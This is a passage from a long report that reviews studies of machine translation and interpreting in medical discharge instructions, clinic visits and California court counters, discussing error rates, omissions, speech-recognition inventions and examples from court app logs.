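| Error severity | 4.69 | 4.66 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) | Yes |

The interval for the Spanish machine translations includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference in meaning. Martos and colleagues call these translations inferior, but the result is better described as inconclusive. The margin also applies to averages, and a few very dangerous sections among many harmless ones could still produce an average difference of 0.03. The counts of clinically impactful errors therefore matter more for safety.

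### From sections to whole documents

A family receives a whole set of instructions, and one bad section is enough to cause trouble. The 34 sets had 148 sections, or about 4.35 each. If errors strike sections independently with probability p, the chance that a set of n sections contains at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For machine-translated Spanish, p is 0.07, so each section has a 0.93 chance of having no clinically impactful errors. The chance that all 4.35 sections have none is 0.93 to the power of 4.35, or about 0.73. The chance of at least one such error is therefore about 27%, close to the 23.5% that the translators found.

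| Translation | Sections with an error | Sets expected to have one | Sets observed to have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 27% | 23.5% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 27% | 11.8% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88.2% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 62% | 58.8% |

The observed figures are all lower than the formula predicts, partly because the sets varied widely in length. If half of the Chinese sets had two sections and half had seven, an error rate of 52% per section would leave errors in 77% of the short sets and 99% of the long ones, for an average of 88%. That matches the observed figure, so differences in length could account for the whole gap in machine-translated Chinese.

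The lengths of the sets cannot account for the professional Spanish result, because at an error rate of 7% the same mixture of lengths would still give about 27%. The professionals' ten bad sections were bunched in only four sets, while the machine's ten were spread over eight. One translator having trouble with one document could produce that pattern, since a misunderstood term tends to recur. It could also be chance, as there were so few sets and the difference between eight and four was not statistically significant.

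The same system looks much safer when errors are counted by section than by family. In Spanish, 93% of sections had no clinically impactful error, yet almost a quarter of families would receive at least one. The risk is highest for long instructions. At 7% per section, a set of 15 sections, about the length of the longest one in Seattle, would have roughly a two in three chance of containing such an error.

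### Would an LLM have done better?

The closest comparison comes from Boston Children's Hospital. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of translating 20 short free-text instructions, averaging 75 words, into six languages: GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), professional translators, and GPT-4o with a professional correcting the result. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing which method had produced each one.

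GPT-4o was about as good as the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, and generally worse in Chinese and Arabic. Its worst results were in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals' translations. Raters preferred its Somali translations 14% of the time. An LLM of that period would therefore probably not have made Seattle's Somali translations acceptable. The two studies used different texts and raters, so they cannot show whether it would have reduced the errors.

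The corrected translations did best overall. Raters preferred them 46.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the professional translations. The corrected translations were also usually much quicker to produce.

| Language | Minutes to translate from scratch | Minutes to correct GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 |
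| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 |

Reviewers may have corrected the Somali drafts too quickly to catch omissions. The Armenian and Somali drafts were the weakest of the six, yet correcting the Somali ones took about a third as long as correcting the Armenian ones. The corrected Somali translations also scored below the professional ones for adequacy, which includes whether all the information is there. Brewster and colleagues do not connect the two findings, but a reviewer who spends under four minutes on a poor draft may well be polishing sentences without checking each one against the English.

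LLM translations into Spanish have been very good. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, translate 100 randomly chosen instructions written by emergency department staff. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two medical interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 for both completeness and severity, where 5 is the best score. Only one translation scored 3 or lower on any measure, because a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", which the team later accepted as a normal Spanish term.

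The gap between Claude's 1% and Seattle's 24% doesn't show that Claude was far safer, because the two studies scored translations differently. The Seattle scorers judged short sections one at a time, while Carreras Tartak and colleagues had reviewers rate each set of instructions as a whole, which makes a missing phrase easier to overlook. Those reviewers also knew they were rating an LLM and had no professional translations to rate alongside it. They rated none of the 100 translations incomplete enough to score 3 or lower, so the true rate of such omissions is probably below about 3%, provided the reviewers noticed them.

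Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested translation into less-studied languages but used very little text. They wrote four sets of instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy, and translated them with the public September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One hospital translator per language scored the Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese results.

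The overall averages were close, at 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The Albanian translator found potential harm in two of the four sets from Copilot and two of the four from Google Translate, and the Portuguese translator found it in one set from each. The translators found none in ChatGPT-4's translations or in any of the Vietnamese ones.

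None of ChatGPT-4's 12 translations had a potentially harmful error, but with so few translations, the true share with one could still be above 20%. Much of the harm the translators described came from abbreviations that the tools mistranslated or left unexplained. Doctors could prevent some of those errors by spelling out abbreviations in the English instructions.

Wu and colleagues cite research in which just 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. For most of the others, the alternative to a machine translation was a page of English, which is a reason to compare machines with that as well as with professionals. For a parent who reads no English, a Spanish translation with the error rate found in Seattle is probably better than English instructions. The Somali one may not be, because a parent who can read it may follow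 a wrong instruction instead of looking for help, as they will when they know they cannot read the page.

### Studies that relied on automatic scores

Some studies of clinical translation rely on automatic scores alone, which say little about omissions and additions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, ran an Australian pilot with two invented palliative care summaries, a simple one for a patient and a technical one for a doctor. They translated both into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese with three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and with the public versions of Google Translate, Bing Translator and DeepL, which did not then offer Vietnamese. They prompted the LLMs to preserve all information, but nobody read the translations to check whether any was missing.

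Instead, the researchers measured how far each translation overlapped with a professional one. Google Translate and the other translation tools generally scored higher on the technical summary. In Arabic, Google Translate scored 0.50 on the overlap measure METEOR and GPT-4o scored 0.33. But the translation company had produced its Arabic version by having a person revise an AI draft, so a tool similar to the one behind the draft would gain an advantage unrelated to accuracy. Overlap measures also treat all words much alike, so a wrong dose may lower the score no more than a different word for "tired".

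The best evidence on newer models has a similar weakness. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking) on 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets in eight languages. They had the models translate each leaflet and then translate it back into English, and compared the result with the original using LaBSE, the similarity program described earlier. Average similarity scores ranged from 0.92 for Gemini to 0.99 for Claude. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, the two low-resource languages, scored about the same as Spanish.

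Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that these models reliably preserve medical meaning, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the translations stay on topic and cover most of the content. The researchers warn that their measures may miss invented doses and reversed instructions. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when translated back in the same way. Claude probably scored higher because a model's literal wording survives back-translation better, not because it was more accurate than the professionals. The study of patient questionnaires mentioned earlier also suggested that literal wording has this advantage.

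Using a different model to translate the text back barely changed the scores, so the models were not simply undoing their own mistakes. The leaflets are public and may have been in the training data, but shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of the combinations of model and language. Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6% after shuffling, which may mean that it had memorised some of the text. The models' translations closely resembled one another, but models trained on similar web text can make the same errors.

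The Haitian Creole result is still encouraging because *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024) found significantly more clinically significant errors in that language than in Spanish or Portuguese. Someone who reads Haitian Creole would need to check the newer models' output to confirm the improvement. The researchers say their data cannot justify relaxing human review, which US federal rules require for critical medical documents.

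### Omissions and additions in psychiatric notes

Few clinical studies sort translation errors by type. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*. They translated 200 Korean interview notes from a hospital's emergency department into English with a small LLM based on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. They chose it because it could run on an ordinary processor inside the hospital, so confidential notes could stay there. Three of the researchers compared every translation with the Korean and classed each error as a misinterpretation, an omission or an addition.

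They found an average of 2.12 errors per 250 words, counting all three types together, and put the separate counts in a supplement. At that rate, a document of the median length in Seattle would contain about two errors. The main text also reports that 137 of the 200 notes had at least two errors of the same type, such as two omissions or two additions.

Kim and colleagues judged that none of these errors was clinically significant or likely to change the diagnosis. That is a much narrower test than the Seattle study's, which counted an error if it could delay care. Their judgment also depends on what the translation is for. In one note the model turned "mother" into "grandmother", which would rarely matter to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the same note later became evidence in an asylum claim, it could seem to contradict what the applicant had said about who raised them.

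The model added more content after it finished translating. The researchers asked it to pick out five diagnostic clues from each note, and 13.4% of the clues it drew from its English translations contained information that was not in the note, compared with 30.2% when it worked directly from the Korean. The researchers call these hallucinations, though many were small, plausible additions, such as a sleep problem in a patient with depression. A hospital that uses an LLM to translate a record and then summarise it has to check both steps.

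### Models from 2026

Radiologists gave newer LLMs middling ratings in a study published in August 2026. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, gave five breast imaging reports to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini in February 2026 and asked for Arabic that a patient could understand. Fifty radiologists, nearly all native Arabic speakers, rated the translations without knowing which model had written them. Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03. Only 6% of the radiologists' average ratings for GPT-5 reached 4.

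The researchers also checked all 15 translations for confusion between the left and right breast, an error that could badly frighten a surgical patient, and found none. This is reassuring, but 15 translations are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 18%. The researchers do not report a similar check of measurements or recommendations. Their prompt had told the models to preserve left and right, measurements and recommendations exactly, an instruction most hurried doctors would not think to include.

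The prompt also allowed the models to add a standard explanation of the report's category, such as "probably benign", as long as it introduced no new medical advice. Such an explanation helps a patient, but the radiologist did not write it. When a system may simplify and explain, a reviewer cannot treat every unmatched sentence as an error and has to decide which additions are acceptable.

Human translators still seem to do better than machines in low-resource languages. *Labadain-MedQA*, published in November 2026, compares human and LLM translations of 100 medical texts into Tetun, which is spoken in Timor-Leste. The human translations averaged 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and the LLM translations 4.18, a much smaller gap than for Somali in the Seattle study. The two gaps are hard to compare because the studies used different texts, raters and scales, and an average of 4.18 does not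 show how many texts contained a dangerous error.

In the Seattle comparison, blinded translators counted clinically impactful errors in translations of real discharge instructions. No one seems to have repeated it with any LLM released in the second half of 2026. The 92% figure for Somali therefore applies to one NMT system from about 2024, and a hospital choosing a tool now would have to run its own test.

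## LingualAI: machine interpreting of spoken medical visits

Patients also need translation during the visit itself. LingualAI is an app built at UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas, to translate conversations between clinicians and patients. It follows the usual chain of speech recognition, translation and synthetic voice, but before translating, it uses the earlier conversation and a vocabulary of medical terms to refine the transcript.

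*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with certified medical interpreters. The researchers work at the university that developed the app.

### How the test worked

The researchers scripted three English–Spanish visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. Two pairs of native speakers acted out each visit, so the app had two recordings of every line to translate. Two interpreters also translated every line.

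Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the audio from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. Nobody told them which versions came from the app, though they may have been able to tell from the synthetic voice. Eight clinicians rated the first visit, seven the second and only four the third, because the task was long and tiring.

Like the Seattle study, this was a non-inferiority test. For each quality, the app passed if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the interpreters' lead was below 0.30 points. The table gives nine of the 12 results.

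| Quality | Interpreters | App | Upper limit of interpreters' lead | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 4.85 | 4.67 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 4.88 | 4.67 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 4.89 | 4.49 | 0.64 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.72 | No |
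| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.49 | No |

The app also failed on pacing, intonation and overall quality. Singh and colleagues conclude that it preserves the medical content but delivers it badly, with odd pauses and a mechanical rhythm. Poor delivery can still lose content, because a patient who cannot make out a word misses it as if the app had left it out.

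### What "non-inferior completeness" means

The app's translations were not as complete as the interpreters'. The interpreters scored higher, and the difference was statistically significant, but it was small enough to fall within the margin. When the researchers tried a margin of 0.20, the one used in Seattle, the app passed only on terminology. (They ran that check on the first two visits alone.)

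An average can also hide one serious omission. Suppose the app had matched the interpreters' 4.87 on 32 of the 33 lines and dropped the last line altogether, so that every rater gave it a 1. Its average would be

$$\frac{32 \times 4.87 + 1}{33} \approx 4.75$$

which is slightly better than the 4.73 it actually scored. The missing line could be a question about drug allergies, and the app would still look nearly as complete as a certified interpreter.

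Only a count of omissions and additions could rule this out, and Singh and colleagues do not give one. They reviewed the raters' comments and the audio, and report that most of the remaining errors were in delivery. Even if a count found no serious omissions in 33 lines, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Agreement among the raters was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31 overall and 0.26 for completeness. Singh and colleagues attribute this to some raters being stricter than others. But at least three-quarters of the completeness ratings were 5, so the low alpha suggests that when one rater heard something missing, others often did not. The raters knew the scenario, the order of the lines and who was speaking. Singh and colleagues do not say in the main text whether the raters also had the original line. Without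 it, a smooth omission is hard to notice, although hearing an interpreter's version of the same line would have exposed some omissions.

The three visits were scripted, which removed much of what makes interpreting difficult. Nobody interrupted, mumbled or talked over a crying child, and the researchers did not test different dialects of Spanish. They propose letting the app handle routine talk and call in an interpreter when the stakes are high or its confidence is low. Low confidence may be a poor sign of missing content, since in the HalOmi tests a translation model's confidence was barely better than guessing at detecting omissions.

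### Commercial apps and unscripted speech

*Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication* (Lee, Khoong and colleagues, 2023), which Singh and colleagues cite, found none of three free apps suitable for two-way clinical conversation. In February 2021, the researchers played 105 clinician phrases and 105 patient phrases to each app. The phrases were short and simple, of the kind people use before and after an operation. Bilingual assessors scored each translation out of 20, and 16 or more counted as acceptable.

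| Direction | Apple iTranslate | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 68% | 84% | 74% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 38% | 41% | 37% | 100% |
| English to Mandarin | 62% | 74% | 76% | 100% |
| Mandarin to English | 39% | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The apps did much worse with patients' speech than with clinicians'. Lee and colleagues suspect that the apps recognised spoken English better than the other two languages. The translation of "I need to pee right now. Where is the bathroom?" left out the first sentence. A question about blood transfusions during surgery became "During the operation, I was not mathematically". Between 24% and 30% of patients' Spanish phrases scored poorly for lost information, and about half or more scored poorly for changed meaning.

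LingualAI did better in this direction, since its scores for accuracy and meaning stayed within the margin for patients' lines too. The apps that Lee and colleagues tested are now nearly six years old, so some of the difference is probably due to improvements in the technology. Some may also be due to the studies using different phrases and raters.

A newer study, *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, used 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded clinic visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept every "ah" and "um". In early 2026 a researcher read them into Google Translate's voice mode for translation into six languages, while trained interpreters worked from the original audio. Professional translators translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know which language or method was involved judged which errors mattered.

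| Language | Clinically wrong, app (of 14) | Clinically wrong, interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Across all six languages, 33.3% of the app's passages were clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. In one of the app's passages, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could change when a patient takes a medicine. Another omitted "autoimmune disease" and added a remark about "self-prevention". Some errors may have arisen in the translation back into English, and 14 passages per language are too few for exact rates. But the Burmese and Swahili results are a strong reason not to apply LingualAI's Spanish scores to other languages.

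Clinicians may notice during a conversation that something is wrong without knowing what. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024), staff at Geneva University Hospitals used a voice app with their own patients. According to the summary in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, staff said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

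### Text that speech recognisers invent

Pauses are a particular danger in spoken translation because a speech recogniser may fill them with words. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of English interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, in spring 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. One speaker mentioned three guys who took care of them, and Whisper added names, jobs, an uncle and a claim to have commanded inmates.

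Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their recordings and 1.2% of the other speakers'. Silence or background noise filled 41% of the aphasia group's recording time, compared with 15% of the others', and Whisper was more likely to invent text in recordings with longer gaps. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people and non-native speakers may face the same problem. Koenecke and colleagues' counts are probably too low, because they looked for text that changed between two runs and so missed any invented text that appeared in both.

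If the system then translates an invented sentence correctly, a reviewer who compares the translation with the transcript will find nothing wrong. The reviewer can find the addition only by checking the recording.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had triggered inventions in Whisper still did so. Koenecke and colleagues found no similar inventions when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies. That comparison favoured the other services because it used only recordings on which Whisper had already failed.

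Later systems have not solved the problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3, which is still widely used, wrote words for 62% of 42 clips that contained only the faint noise of an empty room. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four newer recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. *HalluAudio* (2026) tested several models by asking what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." The question implied that someone had spoken, but an interpreting app waiting for a reply works on the same assumption.

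Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it omit real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had tuned on Malay speech and on recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41% of the short phrases people had actually spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips of a repeated word or phrase, as when a frightened patient says "no, no, no". Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the real phrases, but it still wrote words for almost half of a larger set of real recordings without a voice.

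In clean medical dictation, misheard words are a much bigger problem than invented sentences. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, had one person read 100 English surgical reports to eight systems. Whisper invented text in five transcripts and Heidi in one, while the other six systems invented none. Between 30% and 68% of each system's transcripts contained an error that could mislead a clinician. For example, "nodal metastasis" became "no metastases", so a patient whose cancer had spread could be told that it had not.

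O'Kane and colleagues also had GPT-5 correct the transcripts from one recogniser, a step that resembles LingualAI's refinement of the text before translation. The share of transcripts with a clinically significant error fell from 53% to 30%. But GPT-5 could not correct a wrong number that looked plausible, and it introduced four new errors, including "malignant" for "malformation". Refining a transcript probably helps on balance, but it is also another step at which the app can add something the patient never said.

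### What human interpreters omit and add

Interpreters also leave things out. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* reports that, in studies of recorded Spanish, Hmong and Japanese consultations, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and editorialising, where interpreters put in their own version of what someone said.

Human interpreters can make errors as dangerous as a machine's. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* summarises a 2003 study by Flores and colleagues of 13 recorded children's visits in the United States, in which 63% of the interpreting errors could have had clinical consequences. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on the dose of an antibiotic. One told a mother to put the antibiotic amoxicillin into both of her child's ears to treat an ear infection. Another added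 that a cream meant for a rash on the face should go on the whole body. Some of the interpreters were untrained, and their errors were more likely to have potential clinical consequences.

Flores's 2012 study compared 57 visits to children's emergency departments that used professional interpreters, ad hoc interpreters (such as relatives or untrained staff) or no interpreter. The figures, from *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, are shares of the errors in each group.

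| Share of errors | Professional | Ad hoc | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 42% | 46% | 54% |
| Clinically significant | 12% | 22% | 20% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with an app's error rate because they are not rates per sentence or per visit. They do show how much training matters. Among professional interpreters with more than 100 hours of training, 2% of errors were clinically significant, compared with 12% among those with less.

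Tests that give interpreters and apps the same material provide a better baseline. Lee and colleagues' assessors accepted every phrase from the interpreters, while the 2026 Google Translate study found four of the interpreters' passages (4.8%) clinically wrong. Three of the four came from the one Amharic interpreter, who did almost as badly as the app. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its individual interpreters are, as well as its app.

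Human interpreters may also omit more when interpreting what the patient says. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, which covers 20 emergency patients, untrained interpreters made significantly more omissions and additions from Azeri into Persian than from Persian into Azeri.

### When no interpreter is available

Most emergency patients who need a professional interpreter do not get one. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and found that professionals interpreted in 29% of the visits that needed an interpreter. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults, and the overall rate showed no clear change over nearly three decades. Estimates from single hospitals varied widely, and most came from the United States.

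An app is tempting partly because it is cheap. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs three to four cents with LingualAI and about $7 to $11 with a telephone or video interpreter. The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate each message. They consider that a normal conversational pause, but a patient in pain may well start speaking again before the translation is ready.

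None of these tests compared using an app with having no language help. Lee and colleagues say that having no help is the usual alternative for brief, low-stakes exchanges, but they still advised against using the apps. Singh and colleagues would allow LingualAI as a supplement when an interpreter is delayed or unavailable, which seems reasonable for Spanish if the only alternative is gestures.

In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) would require a professional interpreter for consent, complex diagnoses and mental health, and whenever staff are unsure the patient has understood. That rule offers little help to a team treating an urgent case at night with no interpreter to call. The older apps were weakest at translating what the patient said, so the team can at least ask short questions that the patient can answer without words, such as "Can you please point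 to where it hurts the most?", one of Lee and colleagues' test phrases.

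## CA Court Translator: machine translation at California court counters

For almost five years, clerks in many California courts used an app called CA Court Translator to talk to people who spoke little English. Its logs show how machine translation performed in real conversations, which the tests of medical apps could not show. The clerk and the visitor each spoke or typed into their own device, and the app transcribed any speech and translated the text for the other person.

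Clerks used the app at counters and in self-help centres, where people without a lawyer ask about fines, divorces and restraining orders. A wrong answer there can make someone miss a deadline or lose a chance to reduce a fine before they see a judge.

### The 2020 feasibility report

The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, began looking into machine translation at counters in 2017. A commission on the future of the courts had recommended testing it there, but thought it was not yet accurate enough for hearings. Courts kept their interpreters mainly for hearings, so counter staff often had to work without one. Some courts used telephone interpreters, who cost about $1 to $2 a minute.

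For the Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020), a working group tested software from four companies on scripts of typical counter conversations. The group scored each result from 0 to 5. A 3 meant most words were right and follow-up questions could clear up the meaning, and a 5 was perfect.

| Company | Average score, speech to text | Average score, translation |
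|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| IBM | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The working group recommended a pilot with the highest-scoring company, which was Google. (IBM's 0.5 may reflect a technical fault.) But the test could not show how well the two steps worked together, because the group passed only perfect transcripts on to the translation step. That is a fair way to compare translation engines, but a person at a counter gets the combined result. If software transcribed 80% of messages correctly and then translated 80% of those correctly, only 64% would arrive intact. (These percentages are invented.)

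The group also describes its recordings as English, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the software would recognise a visitor's Spanish. In Lee and colleagues' test of medical apps, from about the same time, the apps did worst on patients' speech.

Even the human translation in the test scripts omitted the "ex-" from "My ex-husband will not leave me alone", rendering it as *Mi esposo no me deja en paz*.

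The group wanted the pilot to focus on English and Spanish. It also wanted the courts to measure the quality of the conversations and save them, so they could study "misspellings, omissions, structural mistakes, or other errors".

### Launch and intended use

The app went live in July 2021, according to a presentation in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). Legal aid groups say it launched around 2020, but the Council did not review the feasibility report until January 2021, and the earliest dated conversation the groups have published is from August 2021.

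Sources also differ on how many courts took part. The 2025 presentation gives 28, an undated slide lists 31 (including one appeal court), and the legal aid groups count at least 32 county courts at various times.

The app offered more than 130 languages and dialects, although the working group had tested only Spanish. For Spanish, it used a Google engine that the courts could adapt with their own terms, and for the other languages it used Google's standard NMT system. A specialist reviewed all the Spanish messages to help improve the app, but the legal aid groups say no one reviewed messages in other languages.

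The Council meant the app to be a last resort for short, simple conversations. It gave courts demonstration videos, but in 2025, nearly four years after launch, it was still developing training on when to use the app and how to word messages. The National Center for State Courts, which was preparing the training, found that the app struggled with long messages, legal terms and conversations about more than one issue or person. It also had trouble transcribing what the public said.

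### Three conversations from the logs

In December 2023, legal aid advocates began requesting records from the Judicial Council and 13 county courts. They published some of the logs with California Rural Legal Assistance's letter *Language Access in California Courts* (19 August 2026). The letter compares the app's output for several messages with translations by a qualified human translator.

The table shows the key parts of three conversations. DUI stands for driving under the influence, and an IUD is a contraceptive device.

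| Source text recorded by the app | App's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| yo tengo un DIU hay | I have an IUD | I have a DUI |
| mi abogado por trámite de papeles está pidiendo el final | my lawyer is asking for an end to the paperwork due to paperwork | my attorney is requesting the final document for paperwork purposes |
| no puedo tramitarla x. Q tengo un diguay | I cannot process it x. I have a diguay | I cannot process it because I have a DUI |
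| Asta después de 3 meses | Up after 3 months | Not until after 3 months |
| Sting the judge to reduce a fever | Picar al juez para bajar la fiebre | None given |

The IUD error began in speech recognition. The visitor apparently said the English letters D-U-I ("dee-you-eye"). The recogniser transcribed them as *DIU*, the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD, followed by *hay*, which sounds like "eye". The translation engine translated *DIU* correctly. "IUD" mistranslates what the visitor said, but a reviewer with only the Spanish transcript might see nothing wrong with it.

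The translation engine made a separate error in the rest of the message. It added a second "paperwork" where the Spanish has only one, and turned a request for a document into a request to end the paperwork. The human translator also relied on inference, supplying "document" from the context, since *el final* literally means "the end".

The clerk asked what paperwork the visitor wanted and whether the case was new or old. The visitor said it was for a new case and that the lawyer wanted proof of payment, and the app wrote "IUD" again. The clerk then asked if the visitor wanted copies of their records and said the court had no case for them.

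The advocates think the clerk probably gave the visitor wrong information because the clerk did not realise that the "new case" was an immigration matter. They take *trámite de papeles* to mean immigration proceedings, as it often does. They also say it is unclear whether the clerk ever understood that the question was about a DUI. But the visitor said *un caso nuevo* ("a new case"), so even a clerk with a perfect translation might have searched for the wrong thing. An interpreter could have asked about both points.

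The second conversation, from 10 December 2021, went wrong because of the visitor's spelling. The visitor typed *diguay*, which is roughly how "DUI" sounds to a Spanish speaker, and the app copied the word unchanged into the English. This is an omission because the word's meaning was lost. It was unusually visible, but the clerk did not ask about the strange word. The app also failed to recognise "x. Q" as shorthand for *porque* ("because").

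"Up after 3 months" mistranslates *asta*, a misspelling of *hasta* ("until"). The visitor had split the sentence across two messages, with the "not" in the first, so a system needed both to translate the second correctly. LingualAI, the medical app described earlier, uses the previous conversation to handle this sort of problem.

The clerk had already offered more time to get a driving licence. After the *diguay* message, the clerk set a deadline, which the app recorded as "by 1:17 this date", probably because the recogniser wrote a spoken date as a time. Seventeen seconds later, the clerk asked again and gave a date, which is now redacted, and the visitor promised to try. If the DUI prevented the visitor from getting a licence for three months, that deadline may have been impossible to meet.

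According to the log, the clerk offered more time 46 seconds before the visitor typed *diguay*, so the misunderstanding affected the deadline but not the decision to offer an extension. The advocates, however, present the offer as a result of the translation error.

In the third conversation, from 24 January 2022, the error again began in speech recognition, this time with the clerk's words. The visitor faced a $700 fine for paying a ticket late and had asked for a payment plan. The clerk was explaining a form people use to ask a judge to reduce or cancel a fine. The recogniser turned the English instruction into "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", and the translation engine translated that faithfully into Spanish for the visitor.

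Eighteen seconds later, the clerk tried again, and this time the app recorded "ask the judge to reduce the fine" and translated it correctly. In their letter, the advocates call the instructions incomprehensible and don't mention the second attempt, although it appears on the log page they attached.

The second attempt had a less obvious problem. The clerk's "Cancel your late fee" became *Cancele su recargo por pago atrasado*. In much of Latin America, *cancelar* also means "to pay", so the visitor could have read this as an order to pay the fee. Twelve minutes earlier in the same log, a visitor had used the word in that sense to explain a late payment. The transcript lacked the accents that distinguish "I did not pay" from "do not pay", and the clerk received "do not pay it on time".

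### Other errors, and who could notice them

A clerk can catch a recognition error in their own English by reading the transcript. During a Punjabi speaker's divorce case, a clerk apparently trying to say "no community debt" took almost a minute to get the app to write "debt", after it had written "deaths", "deps", "deck" and "deaths" again. Clerks cannot do the same for translations into a language they cannot read, or for the transcript of a visitor's speech.

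The logs and the letter contain other errors of both kinds.

| What the speaker meant | What the other person received | Where the error began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, on a plea offer: "no contest" | Spanish for "there is no competition" | Translation | Not reported |
| Punjabi speaker: "I do not have so much money" | "I have so much money" | Translation, by the advocates' account | The speaker said "I have no money" 34 seconds later |
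| Spanish speaker, afraid that someone might hurt them | "I'll be scared If you do something to me" | Translation | The clerk told them to contact law enforcement |
| Clerk, asking for a person's name, phone number and address for a restraining order | Arabic that asks who receives the phone number and address of the order | Missing punctuation in the transcript | About four minutes later, the clerk explained where to file the forms |
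| Spanish speaker, probably referring to the judge (*juez*) | "Thursday" (*jueves*) | Speech recognition | The clerk asked the question again |
| Visitor whose meaning is unclear | "Honda navi" | Speech recognition | The clerk ended the conversation |

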